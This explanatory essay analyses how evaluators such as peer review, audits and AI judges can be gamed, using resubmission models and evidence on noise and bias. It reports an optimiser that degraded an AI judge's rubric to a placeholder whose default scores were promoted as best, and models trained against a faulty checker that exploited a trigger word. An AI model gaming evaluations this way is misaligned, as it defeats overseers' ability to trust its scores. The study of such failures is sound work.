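# Can a consistent evaluator be gamed? Determinism, randomization and memory compared

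## Evaluators, their errors and what gaming means

Many rewards depend on a verdict. A journal accepts or rejects a paper, a tax authority accepts or disputes a return, an examiner passes or fails a candidate, and a program ranks the entries on a leaderboard. The evaluator is the person, institution or program that gives the verdict. The submitter is the party being judged, who chooses what to submit, how often to try and whether to follow the rules.

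Gaming means getting a better verdict without the quality or compliance that the verdict should certify. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to science, writing that authors should not be able to raise a paper's scores easily "without genuine improvement of scientific content". Submitters can game an evaluator by trying again until they get a lucky verdict, exploiting a known fault in the judging, or cheating where nobody checks.

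An automated process can game an evaluator without any bad intent. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that rewrote the instructions of an AI judge of computer code, keeping whichever version brought the judge's ratings closest to a set of reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing usable ratings, and the surrounding software filled in a default of 3 out of 5 for everything. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's earlier 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the software promoted the placeholder version as the best so far.

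### Two views of consistency

People who think a perfectly consistent evaluator would do much to stop gaming begin with the role of luck in acceptance. In *Throwback Thursday*, the machine-learning researcher Raffel (2026) divides conference papers into the clearly bad, the clearly outstanding and a "messy middle" where acceptance is close to a coin flip. Outstanding papers are rare and slow to write, so an author whose career depends on the number of acceptances does best to write many middling papers and resubmit each one until it is accepted. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) raises the same worry about authors who can resubmit premature work with minor tweaks and face no penalty.

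*Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) puts the argument into a mathematical model of a journal. Less accurate reviewing weakens the link between a paper's quality and its chance of acceptance, so more authors take a chance and submit. The extra papers force editors to overwork their best reviewers or recruit weaker ones, which reduces accuracy further. If the journal always gave the same paper the same verdict, resubmitting it would not help.

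The opposing view is that a constant fault is easier to learn than a changing one. Baumann and colleagues respond to the claim that AI reviewers are more consistent than human ones by arguing that human reviewers make different errors from one another. What works on one reviewer may fail on the next, and some of the errors cancel when an editor combines several reviews. AI reviewers with similar training share their errors, so one way of rewriting papers can raise scores across all of them.

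An experiment by Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, supports this second view. They trained language models on arithmetic problems, rewarding the answers that a deliberately faulty checking program accepted. Moderate random mistakes in the checker slowed learning but hardly changed the models' final accuracy. The outcome was much worse when the checker wrongly accepted any answer that contained a certain word. With one such word the models' true accuracy stalled, and with another it fell almost to zero. In game theory, *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (2024) shows how a player in a repeated game can beat each of several kinds of deterministic, biased opponent in nearly every round. An evaluator usually differs from such an opponent because it loses nothing when a good item passes, but being able to predict it is still an advantage. People who hold this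 view want some randomness, or a record of past dealings, in addition to consistency.

The two camps are partly talking about different errors. Raffel's author benefits from an error that changes between attempts, whereas the models in the arithmetic experiment benefited from one that stayed the same.

### Bias and noise

Bias is the part of an evaluator's error that stays the same each time, such as a habit of giving extra marks for length. Noise is the part that changes between judgments of the same item. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate the difference in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* with teams at a shooting range. A team whose rifle has a bent sight puts its shots close together but away from the bull's-eye, while a team of poor shots scatters them all around it.

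Suppose an evaluator's score for an item is too high by *b* on average, and that on any one occasion it also differs from this average by a random amount *e*. The noise *e* averages zero and has standard deviation *σ* (a measure of its typical size). The error on that occasion is *b* + *e*, and its square is *b*² + 2*be* + *e*². Over many judgments the middle term averages out to zero, which leaves

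mean squared error = *b*² + *σ*²

or bias squared plus the variance of the noise. In an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman calls the equation "completely trivial" and still thinks it extremely important, because it gives noise the same standing as bias.

Bias and noise can reduce accuracy equally but affect gaming differently. An evaluator that always scores 5 points too high has a mean squared error of 25, and so does one that is right on average with noise of standard deviation 5. Resubmitting the same item cannot raise its score with the first evaluator but may with the second. Once somebody notices the first evaluator's bias, raising the pass mark by 5 points cancels it. A bias becomes dangerous when it depends on something the submitter can change, such as the length, format or wording of the item. Arbuzov (2026) similarly notes in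 *Decision System Engineering* that a bias can change a leaderboard's winner only if it favors some entries over others.

Kahneman and Arbuzov distinguish bias from noise differently. Kahneman focuses mostly on "system noise", the differences between people who do the same job, including stable ones, such as one judge always being harsher than another. Arbuzov counts any error that stays with an individual evaluator as bias and keeps "noise" for error that is drawn afresh at each judgment. The distinction that matters to a submitter is whether the error will recur at the next attempt. One reviewer's harshness is a bias for an author who will meet that reviewer again, but it is part of the journal's noise if the journal picks new reviewers each time.

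Noise is also much easier to measure than bias. Kahneman and colleagues note that the scatter of the shots is visible from the back of the target, even though the bull's-eye is not. An organisation can give the same case to several of its staff and compare their answers without knowing which is right. In an example Nesterak cites from *Noise*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, insurance executives expected their underwriters' figures to vary by about 10 percent, but the actual variation was nearer 55 percent. Measuring bias requires a trusted reference value, which doesn't exist for many things, including the quality of a scientific paper. An organisation can therefore show that its evaluator is consistent long before it can show that the evaluator's judgments are correct.

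### Three things called consistency

An evaluator is repeatable if it gives the same verdict every time it evaluates exactly the same item. This is what "consistent" usually means in the debate about resubmission, and what it means here when used alone. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (1994) similarly defines repeatability as the closeness of results when one operator tests identical items with the same method and equipment within a short time. The current edition, ISO (2023), still requires the items to be identical.

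Software can judge the same item differently from one run to the next, because many AI judges involve chance. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent of three language models on one test set gave the same judgment on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Even small variation can matter when scores are close. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, ran its AI judge ten times on each of 200 sampled items per task. The remaining uncertainty in the average scores was small enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as large as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking.

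A repeatable evaluator can also be inaccurate. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two AI judges score 300 short answers three times each on a scale of 0 to 100. One judge gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, the other for 92.3%. Compared with the average of nine human raters, the first scored 23 points too high and the second nearly 10. Subtracting a fixed amount from each judge's scores would not have made them accurate, because they also correlated only weakly with the human scores (0.28 and 0.34). Both judges were small models, already old by 2026, so the results are weak evidence about the best current systems.

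An evaluator is invariant if it gives the same verdict to items that differ only in ways that should not matter. The fractions 1/2 and 0.5 are equal, but a program that compares strings may consistently accept one and reject the other. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports an audit of widely used programs for checking mathematical answers. Four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. A submitter who is free to reword an item can therefore change the verdict of a perfectly repeatable evaluator.

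The third meaning is agreement between evaluators. The nearest ISO term is reproducibility, which covers different operators using different equipment on identical items. The same audit found that two configurations of a single checking library disagreed on 49.9% of the rewritten answers. Human committees are not much more consistent. In 2021 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent a sample of its submissions to two separate committees, and the second rejected 50.6% of the papers the first had accepted (NeurIPS, 2021). A paper rejected by one committee had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by another. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) examined a 2014 run of the experiment and attributed half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores to subjective opinion.

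High agreement can be a bad sign, though, if the evaluators agree because they share a bias. Arbuzov calculates that averaging the scores of twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduces the noise to 0.29 of a single evaluator's. The bias falls only about as much as it would with 1.1 independent evaluators, so the panel looks far more reliable than any one member but is almost as biased.

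### Where randomness and memory come in

An evaluator can use chance to decide which cases to check or what verdict to give. A tax authority that picks one in fifty returns at random and audits them under fixed rules has random checks and repeatable verdicts. Taxpayers can therefore predict the result of an audit without knowing whether they will be audited.

*Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (Tang, Handfield and Garcia, 2026) provides a clear example of chance in the verdict itself. In its thought experiment, authors may enter a lottery in which the journal rejects papers at random before anyone reads them. This deliberate randomness is meant to give reviewers more time for the remaining papers and so reduce noise, the randomness nobody chose, in their reviews.

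Memory is a record of past submissions, verdicts or conduct that affects how an evaluator treats the next case. A memoryless evaluator treats the tenth attempt as if it were the first. The record may be attached to the submission. Some journals let the first set of reviews follow a manuscript when the author sends it elsewhere, which Bergstrom and Gross call portable peer review. This can also happen informally. Jeff Phillips, commenting on the blog post *The negative impacts of random conference decisions* (2014), recalled program committees that held a paper's earlier rejection against it.

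The record may instead be about the submitter, as when a tax authority audits last year's evader more often this year, whatever the new return contains. Rewording a paper may keep the evaluator from matching it to a record of the earlier version, but it doesn't affect a record of the author.

### Some terms from game theory

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what the others do. Suppose a contest charges 10 to enter and pays 100 to those who pass. Someone with a 15% chance of passing expects to win 15, so entering is the best response. Someone with a 5% chance expects to win only 5 and should stay out. A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which everyone is playing a best response to everyone else. In the equilibrium of the lottery that Tang and colleagues describe, researchers whose papers fall below a quality cutoff enter, since they have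 little to lose, and the rest stay out.

A mixed strategy is a plan for choosing among actions at random with set probabilities. A ticket inspector who rolls a die each morning and boards the tram only on a six is using a mixed strategy. These strategies are central to inspection games, the branch of game theory about checking on people who may break the rules.

Commitment is the evaluator's ability to announce a policy first and have others believe it will follow that policy. A tax office might promise to audit one return in ten, then find it cheaper to audit none once the returns are in. If taxpayers expect this, the promise won't deter them from cheating. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) shows that a model in which the inspector leads by announcing a strategy fits these problems naturally. *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues,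 2023) treats conferences the same way. The conference commits to an acceptance rule, and authors respond by submitting or going elsewhere.

Discounting means counting a later reward for less than an immediate one. With a discount factor of 0.9 per round, an acceptance worth 100 today is worth 90 if it comes one round later and 81 if it comes two rounds later. Zhang and colleagues apply this discount to each round of resubmission. When authors are more patient, repeated submission can become worthwhile for papers further below the official quality threshold. Zhang and colleagues call the difference between the official threshold and the quality at which repeated submission becomes worthwhile the resubmission gap.

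### A running example

A simple scoring rule is enough to compare the defences with numbers:

score = true quality + 8 points if the item has a certain surface feature + noise

The feature might be extra length or a fashionable format. It takes almost no effort to include and doesn't improve true quality. At every attempt, the evaluator draws new noise from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0.

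| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Acceptance threshold (pass mark) | 70 |
| True quality of the weak item | 64 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 5 |
| Bonus for the surface feature | 8 |

The evaluator is unbiased on items without the feature, so its mean squared error on them is 5² = 25. On items with the feature, its mean squared error is 8² + 5² = 89. The weak item should fail by 6 points. Its submitter can hope for a lucky draw, add the feature, or do both, and can resubmit after a rejection unless a rule forbids it.

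## Why noisy verdicts reward resubmission

Suppose a submitter has probability *p* of passing on each attempt, and the evaluator draws fresh noise every time. The chance of failing *k* attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of passing at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The weak item in the running example passes only if the noise adds at least 6 points, or 1.2 standard deviations, which happens 11.5% of the time. If the item is resubmitted unchanged, it has about a 46% chance of passing within five attempts and about a 71% chance within ten.

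Resubmission helps weak items more than strong ones. An item of quality 76 is as far above the pass mark as the weak item is below it, and it passes 88.5% of the time on the first attempt. The gap between the two items' chances of passing shrinks from 77 percentage points with one attempt each to 29 points if both submitters make up to ten attempts.

### When another attempt is worth making

Trying again may not be worthwhile, even for a submitter who could pass eventually. *Will anyone review this paper?* (2025), Bergstrom and Gross's preprint of the journal model described earlier, uses the simplest rule, in which an author submits when the chance of acceptance exceeds the cost of submitting divided by the value of acceptance. If submitting costs a fifth of what acceptance is worth, the break-even point is a 20% chance.

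In Zhang and colleagues' basic model, the drawback of resubmitting is delay. A prestigious, memoryless conference commits to an acceptance threshold, and authors know exactly how good their papers are. In each round, they either submit to the conference or choose an alternative that accepts everything, such as a preprint site. Acceptance at the conference is worth *V* > 1, and the alternative is worth 1. Authors discount either outcome by a factor *η* for each round of waiting.

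Let *U* be the value of submitting until the paper gets in. With probability *p* the author receives *V* in this round. Otherwise the author is in the same position one round later, which is worth *ηU* today. So

*U* = *pV* + (1 − *p*)*ηU*

and solving for *U* gives

*U* = *pV* / (1 − *η*(1 − *p*))

Submitting is better than the sure alternative when *U* is greater than 1. Rearranging gives the rule

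*p* > (1 − *η*) / (*V* − *η*) = 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* = (*V* − *η*) / (1 − *η*)

The number *ρ* measures how attractive the conference is. With *V* = 5 and *η* = 0.7, the break-even probability is 0.3/4.3, or about 7% per round. The weak item's 11.5% is well above that, so submitting it until it passes is worth 1.51, about 50% more than the sure alternative. More patient authors will accept worse odds. With *η* = 0.9, the break-even probability is only 2.4%.

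These authors learn nothing new from a rejection, because they already know their papers' quality. Anyone who finds the first attempt worthwhile therefore keeps resubmitting until the paper is accepted. Zhang and colleagues also find that capping the number of attempts does not change the break-even probability, and that attaching old reviews mainly reduces reviewing work. A later section covers both rules.

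### How far the real standard falls below the pass mark

The resubmission gap is the distance from the pass mark down to the de facto threshold, the quality at which an author is indifferent between submitting and not submitting. Authors keep submitting work above this threshold until it is accepted, and never submit work below it.

With one score per round and normally distributed noise, the de facto threshold is 1.48 standard deviations of the noise below the pass mark. An item at that threshold passes exactly 7% of the time, and a normal variable exceeds its mean by at least 1.48 standard deviations about 7% of the time. In the running example the gap is 7.4 points, so with a pass mark of 70, everything above about 62.6 gets in, including the weak item.

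The gap doesn't depend on the pass mark or on how many good and bad items there are. It is proportional to the noise, and it vanishes when the noise does:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Weak item's chance per attempt | De facto threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27.4% | 55.2 |
| 5 | 11.5% | 62.6 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 67.0 |
| 1 | practically 0 | 68.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 70 |

Noise can also push the de facto threshold above the pass mark if acceptance is worth only slightly more than the alternative. With *V* = 1.2 and *η* = 0.7, authors submit only if they have at least a 60% chance of acceptance. The de facto threshold is then about 71.3, so authors never submit some items that deserve to pass.

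If the size of the gap is known, an evaluator can correct for it by raising the pass mark. In the running example, a pass mark of 77.4 keeps out everything below 70. But an item of quality 70 then has only a 7% chance of passing on each attempt and needs more than 14 attempts on average, and an item of quality 76 has a 39% chance. Zhang and colleagues call this the resubmission paradox. Every paper that authors submit gets in eventually, yet the conference may reject most of them in any given round.

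Lowering the pass mark so that good papers are accepted the first time reduces the total reviewing load only if items are considerably scarcer near the new cutoff. In this model the expected number of attempts depends only on how far an item is above the de facto threshold, so a lower pass mark replaces one group of borderline items with another of lower quality. Suppose the evaluator lowers the mark from 77.4 back to 70. An item of quality 76 now passes 88.5% of the time and needs fewer reviews, but items between 62.6 and 70 become worth submitting. One of quality 63 passes about 8% of the time and needs around 12 attempts.

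Bergstrom and Gross reach a similar result for journals with a fixed number of places. If authors know their papers' quality and can try an unlimited number of equivalent journals, only the papers good enough to fill the available places are ever submitted, and all of them are eventually published. Reviewing then serves only to make the odds of acceptance poor enough to discourage weaker submissions. So when submitters are well informed, a noisy evaluator can still maintain the standard it wants, but only through a great deal of repeated judging.

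### The cost in reviews

Zhang and colleagues calculate this loss in a model where half the papers are good and half are bad. Each reviewer has a fixed probability of judging a paper correctly, and the conference asks for three reviews per round. It chooses the most lenient acceptance rule that still discourages authors from submitting bad papers. As before, *V* = 5 and *η* = 0.7.

If reviewers are right 60% of the time, a bad paper gets three favourable reviews with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%. Authors would start submitting bad papers if the chance of acceptance reached 7%, so the conference has to require near-unanimous approval. A good paper then passes only about 22% of the time and needs about 13 reviews before it is accepted. Half of all papers are bad and are never submitted, so the average is about 6.7 reviews per paper written.

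With reviewers who are right 70% of the time, the conference can accept some papers with two favourable reviews out of three. Good papers then pass about 44% of the time, and the average falls to 3.4 reviews per paper. With perfect reviewers, each good paper needs a single round of three reviews, and the average is 1.5. Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% thus halves the number of reviews. Adding reviewers is less effective, because each one adds a review to every round. In the settings that Zhang and colleagues studied, asking for more than three reviews was rarely worthwhile.

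These calculations assume that authors know how good their work is, but authors are often wrong. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of people who submitted papers to NeurIPS in 2021. The median author gave their paper about a 70% chance of acceptance, but the acceptance rate was about 26%.

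Uncertain authors learn from rejection, but slowly when verdicts are noisy. Suppose an author thinks an item is equally likely to have a quality of 76 or 60. An item of quality 60 passes only 2.3% of the time, and an author who knew its quality would never submit it. The uncertain author starts with an estimated 45% chance of passing. That estimate falls to 11% after one rejection, still above the 7% break-even point, and to 3.5% after a second. If the standard deviation of the noise were 2.5 instead of 5, one rejection would make the author stop. Bergstrom and Gross find the same effect in their model with several journals, where noisier reviews lead more authors to persist after a rejection.

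### How noisy real verdicts are

NeurIPS measured the noise in its decisions directly by having two committees review the same papers. In the 2014 experiment, which Cortes and Lawrence organised as program chairs, both committees accepted 22 of the 166 papers and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 25.9%. In the 2021 experiment, the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Committees choosing at random at the same acceptance rate would have disagreed on 35.1%.

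The 2021 experiment also shows how much a second attempt helps. Each of the two committees accepted 22.7% of the papers on average, but 34.2% were accepted by at least one of them. The repeated-try formula with *p* = 22.7% predicts 40.2%, which is too high because excellent papers tend to pass both times and very weak ones tend to fail both times. The formula is right for a single item with its own *p*, but it overstates the benefit of retrying when *p* is the average of a mixed group.

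The same caution applies to the 14.9% average chance that the other committee would have accepted a rejected paper. This is about twice the 7% break-even point, so many authors would do well to try again, but the average includes both near misses and papers with almost no chance. Authors seemed to understand the value of a second attempt. After the first reviews came out, they withdrew ordinary papers at a 45% higher rate than duplicated ones. Beygelzimer and colleagues suspect that this was because the duplicated papers had two chances of acceptance.

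The 2021 results allow a rough estimate of the resubmission gap at a real conference. The two committees' average scores for a paper had a correlation of 0.586. If each average is the paper's quality plus independent normal noise, the standard deviation of the noise is about 0.84 times that of quality. This model predicts disagreement on about 22% of papers, close to the actual 23.0%. With *V* = 5 and *η* = 0.7, the gap is about 1.24 standard deviations of quality. A conference that accepts 22.7% of papers per round would then have a de facto threshold near the 40th percentile, and repeated resubmission would be the best strategy for about 60% of papers. The true share could be quite different, because the values of *V* and *η* are only illustrative and the pool of submissions includes earlier rejects and excludes papers that were never submitted.

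According to Beygelzimer and colleagues, more than a third of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other high-quality venues. Luck can't explain all of these acceptances, since authors often revise between attempts and some of the papers were good to begin with.

Closing the resubmission gap with a higher pass mark would have a drawback, because the verdict in any single round would depend even more on luck. If the 2021 committees had accepted only the papers they picked for talks and "spotlight" presentations, each would have rejected nearly nine in ten of the other's choices.

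Nobody has published a duplicate-review experiment on this scale since, but two recent analyses estimate the noise at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, from its public scores. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, fitted a statistical model to the reviews of 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025 and simulated second committees. The second committees disagreed with the first on 20 to 25% of papers, with no robust trend over time. These figures may be too low. When Huang tested the method against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, leaving out withdrawn papers, it predicted 21.9% disagreement with four reviewers per paper, but the actual figure was 26.6%.

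*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) finds that the noise is growing. In simulations based on the scores reviewers gave before any discussion, new reviewers would have accepted 56% of the papers accepted in 2023, but only 47% of those accepted for the 2027 conference. A paper in the top tenth by quality was rejected 13% of the time in 2023 and 25% of the time in 2027. Through 2025, the noise grew because fewer papers stood out. Reviewers of the same paper disagreed about as much as before, but their disagreement changed more outcomes. Most of the sharp decline in consistency in 2027 came from a coarser rating scale and fewer reviews per paper.

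The two analyses are compatible, because Huang used post-discussion scores, and Arbuzov and colleagues also find no trend in those. It isn't clear that discussion makes verdicts more repeatable, though. Discussion brings reviewers on the same committee closer together, but in the 2021 experiment it barely changed the correlation between the two committees' scores, which was 0.575 before and 0.586 after. Whether or not the randomness in verdicts is growing, it has been large enough to reward resubmission since it was first measured.

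### Fees and delays

An evaluator can charge a fixed fee per attempt to discourage resubmission, without keeping any record of past attempts. The weak item needs 8.7 attempts on average, and the item of quality 76 needs 1.1, so the weak item's submitter pays nearly eight times as much on average, even though the evaluator can't tell the two items apart in advance.

In the model of Zhang and colleagues, rejection costs nothing but time. Adding a fee *f* for each attempt, in the same units as *V*, changes the submission rule to

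*p* > (1 − *η* + *f*) / (*V* − *η*)

A fee of 0.2, which is 4% of the value of acceptance, raises the break-even probability from 7% to 11.6%, just enough to deter the weak item's submitter. Closing the gap completely would require a break-even probability of 50%, which takes a fee of 1.85, more than a third of the value of acceptance. Such a fee would also leave little gain for submitters whose items are only slightly above the pass mark.

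Delay has a similar effect. If each round takes twice as long, the discount factor per round falls from 0.7 to 0.49 and the break-even probability rises to 11.3%. The de facto threshold is then just under 64, and the weak item is barely worth submitting.

Economists have used this reasoning to defend the slowness of academic journals. Leslie (2005), in *Are delays in academic publishing necessary?*, points out that without delays or other significant deterrents, an author's best strategy is to start at the most prestigious journal and work down. Azar (2005), in *The Review Process in Economics*, argues that the wait for a first decision is the main burden of submitting an existing manuscript, and that shortening it would bring in many more low-quality papers. Rejection rates would rise, and papers would go through more rounds before publication, offsetting some of the time saved. Zhang and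 colleagues make the same point about conferences, where faster decisions and quick rejections without review help authors but also make weak papers easier to resubmit.

Fees and delays both deter some authors they shouldn't. A fee matters less to an author with a generous grant, and a delay matters less to one with a permanent job. Cotton (2013), in *Submission Fees and Response Times in Academic Publishing*, finds that when authors differ in their ability or willingness to pay and to wait, a journal maximises its quality by combining moderate fees with moderate delays. *An Application Game with Fees and Time Costs* also shows that either a fee or a delay can keep out applicants who are unlikely to qualify, and that delays affect tenured and untenured academics differently.

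Competition between journals limits both methods. Bergstrom and Gross conjecture that if one journal raises the cost of submitting, the best authors will go elsewhere, because they were likely to get in anyway and gain little from having fewer competitors. Weaker authors gain more from the improved odds and may be more likely to submit. A journal acting alone could therefore end up with worse submissions.

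A scoring program that returns verdicts immediately and charges no fee provides no such deterrent. As the loss from waiting disappears, *η* approaches 1 and the break-even probability approaches zero. With *η* = 0.99 and no fee, a 0.25% chance of passing per attempt is enough, and the de facto threshold in the running example falls to about 56, 14 points below the pass mark.

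## What a perfectly consistent evaluator prevents, and under what conditions

If resubmitting a rejected item can succeed because the evaluator's verdicts are noisy, removing the noise should prevent this. When the verdict on an item *x* is a fixed function *f*(*x*), an evaluator that has rejected *x* will reject it again each time it is resubmitted.

1. Submitting *x* again produces the verdict *f*(*x*), which is another rejection.
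2. The submitter gains nothing and pays *c*, the cost of the attempt.
3. If *c* is greater than zero, the submitter does better by stopping.

Without noise, a fee of one cent is enough to close the resubmission gap, and the de facto threshold equals the pass mark of 70. With noise of standard deviation 5, closing the gap by fees alone took a fee of more than a third of the value of acceptance.

The argument holds even if some verdicts are wrong. An evaluator could draw its noise once for each item and reuse that draw whenever the item comes back. The weak item would still have an 11.5% chance of passing, but resubmitting it would not raise that chance. The 77-percentage-point gap between it and an item of quality 76 would therefore no longer shrink with repeated attempts. However, 11.5% of items of quality 76 would fail permanently, whereas an evaluator that redrew its noise each time would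 eventually accept nearly all of them.

The argument has four premises: the item stays the same, the submitter faces only one evaluator, the standard doesn't change between attempts, and the evaluator is repeatable. Each often fails in practice.

### Edited items

A submitter can change a few sentences and resubmit the item. If the evaluator is repeatable but not invariant, the new version may get a different verdict. In the worst case, the errors on different versions are independent, and submitting ten versions of the weak item gives the same 71% chance of success as ten attempts with a noisy evaluator.

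The errors on two versions are usually correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, a weak item that has just failed has about an 8.5% chance of passing after an edit, which is still above the 7% break-even point from the earlier model, so the edit is worth trying. If the correlation is 0.9, the chance is about 4%, and the submitter should give up. An evaluator therefore has to be nearly, but not perfectly, invariant to deter this kind of retry. These figures assume that the edit is blind. An edit aimed at a known bias can pass much more often, as the next section explains.

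Designers of statistical databases have faced the same problem. Such a database lets analysts count the people who meet certain conditions, such as men aged 37 in a particular postcode, without seeing anyone's record. The system adds noise to each count to protect individuals. If it generated new noise every time, an analyst could ask the same question 100 times and average the answers, which would reduce the noise to a tenth.

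Diffix, a commercial system, used "sticky" noise to prevent this. As *Diffix-Birch* (2018) explains, the software uses each condition in a query to set the starting point, or seed, of a random-number generator. The same seed always produces the same noise, so repeating a question reveals nothing new. A second layer of noise also depends on which people the query matches.

Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018), in *When the Signal is in the Noise*, showed how to get around this defence. Diffix seeded its noise from the literal text of a condition, so analysts could get fresh draws by rewriting a query in a logically equivalent form. The second layer of noise also leaked information about the people it was supposed to protect. On four real datasets, the attack inferred a private attribute for at least 93% of people, with an accuracy of 93% to 97%. It took a median of 304 queries per person,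 but a version that targeted about half of the people needed at most 32. Gadotti and colleagues concluded that limiting the number of queries would not have solved the problem.

Diffix matched queries by wording when it should have matched them by meaning. An evaluator that ties its verdict to the exact text of a submission has the same weakness.

AI judges can also be far more repeatable than they are invariant. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 16 of them, including leading models from early 2026, on choosing the better of two answers, with the deliberate randomness in their outputs turned off. Average test-retest reliability, where 1 is perfect, was 0.943 on an easier benchmark and 0.911 on a harder one. Yet swapping the order of the two answers changed a median of 9% of verdicts on the easier benchmark and 17% on the harder one. Submitters seldom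 control the order, and an evaluator can guard against the problem by judging both orders, but no equally simple check covers every possible change of wording.

### Several evaluators

An author can take a rejected paper to another journal, and a company can replace its auditor. Suppose five evaluators are each perfectly repeatable, but their errors on an item are independent and have a standard deviation of 5. The weak item has a 46% chance of passing with at least one of them, the same as in five attempts with a single noisy evaluator.

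Credit ratings show what happens when the submitter can also hide unfavourable verdicts. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, modelled a market in which each agency's rating is unbiased but the issuer of an asset sees several and publishes only the best. If the errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, the better of two ratings is 2.8 points too high on average, and the best of five is 5.8 points too high. Issuers gain little from shopping for ratings on simple assets, because agencies largely agree about them. Published ratings become more inflated when assets are complex, because agencies disagree more, and when more agencies compete. If issuers had to publish every rating they obtained, investors could average them and the inflation would disappear.

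The best evidence that this kind of shopping works comes from auditing. An unfavourable audit opinion can lower a company's share price and make it harder to raise money, so managers have a reason to dismiss an auditor who is about to issue one. Early American studies found that new auditors' first opinions were generally no more favourable than the old auditors' last ones, and concluded that such "opinion shopping" was futile. But a company that changes auditors may be in worsening trouble, and its old auditor might have given it a harsher opinion than the new one did.

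Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, dealt with this by using data on companies that kept their auditors as well as those that switched. He predicted what opinion each company would have received if it had made the opposite choice. In the UK, the prospect of a better opinion strongly predicted which companies switched.

*Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) found the same pattern in the United States, where companies had to report auditor changes and recent disagreements promptly to the regulator. Lennox estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of auditor dismissals between 1996 and 1998. These dismissals came later in the reporting period than others, perhaps because managers waited for a clearer idea of what the existing auditor would say. Audit committees, the board members who oversee auditing, were more likely to disapprove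 of these dismissals, and independent members were more likely to leave committees that disapproved. The 17% figure depends on the statistical model, since nobody can observe the opinion that a dismissed auditor would have given.

Later studies examined whether a company has to change audit firms to get a different verdict. In Spain, Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, found successful shopping between audit firms but none between partners in the same firm. In American data from 2000 to 2017, *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019) found that companies avoided warnings about their survival by moving to another office of the same firm. But successful switching was more common among companies with a low risk of bankruptcy, and the successful switchers tended to choose offices that issued few false alarms. Some of them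 were probably escaping an evaluator that was consistently wrong about them, which a rule against shopping would prevent.

As with rating agencies, competition seems to make the problem worse. The Trusted Professional's *Study*, a news item for accountants, describes research that found more opinion shopping where audit firms competed more.

Shopping for a lenient judge could be especially effective when the judges are AI models. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models graded 977 Brazilian student essays three times each on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model scored 30 points above the human graders on average, and the harshest scored 189 points below them. On four sets of English essays, the gap between the most lenient and the harshest model was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. The correlation between a judge's scores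 and human scores, a common measure of quality, doesn't reflect such differences. It was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 models on the Brazilian essays.

Based on Sunkavalli's breakdown of the variation in scores, two scores for the same essay typically differ by about 61 points if they come from the same judge and by about 139 points if they come from different judges. A student who can choose the judge therefore has much more to gain from switching judges than from resubmitting to the same one. An organisation can prevent switching by assigning the judge.

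### A changing standard

A single evaluator can still reward resubmission if its pass mark changes. Suppose the evaluator measures quality perfectly, but the pass mark varies from round to round, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5. The weak item then passes 11.5% of the time, the same as when the pass mark was fixed and the scores were noisy. The pass mark varies like this at a conference with a fixed number of places, because the quality needed for acceptance depends on that year's other submissions.

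AI judges can change when their providers update them. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and average severity shifted in every pair. One update lowered scores by 133 points, and another raised them by 125. A student who narrowly failed before the update that raised scores would have had good reason to resubmit the same essay afterward.

An organisation can detect such shifts by having both versions grade a fixed set of essays. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five changes with at least 86% probability. The smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays. An organisation can't always keep using the old version, however. The provider of one model cut off access to it during the study.

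The wording of an AI judge's instructions is also part of its standard. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reworded the instructions for two small OpenAI models without changing their meaning, and had the models compare pairs of answers to ten questions. The answer that won most of the 20 trials changed in 5 of 20 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 10% to nearly 50%. Some of the close majorities might also have changed on a rerun with the original wording.

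### Hidden randomness

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so the same input should always lead to the same verdict, but in practice it often doesn't.

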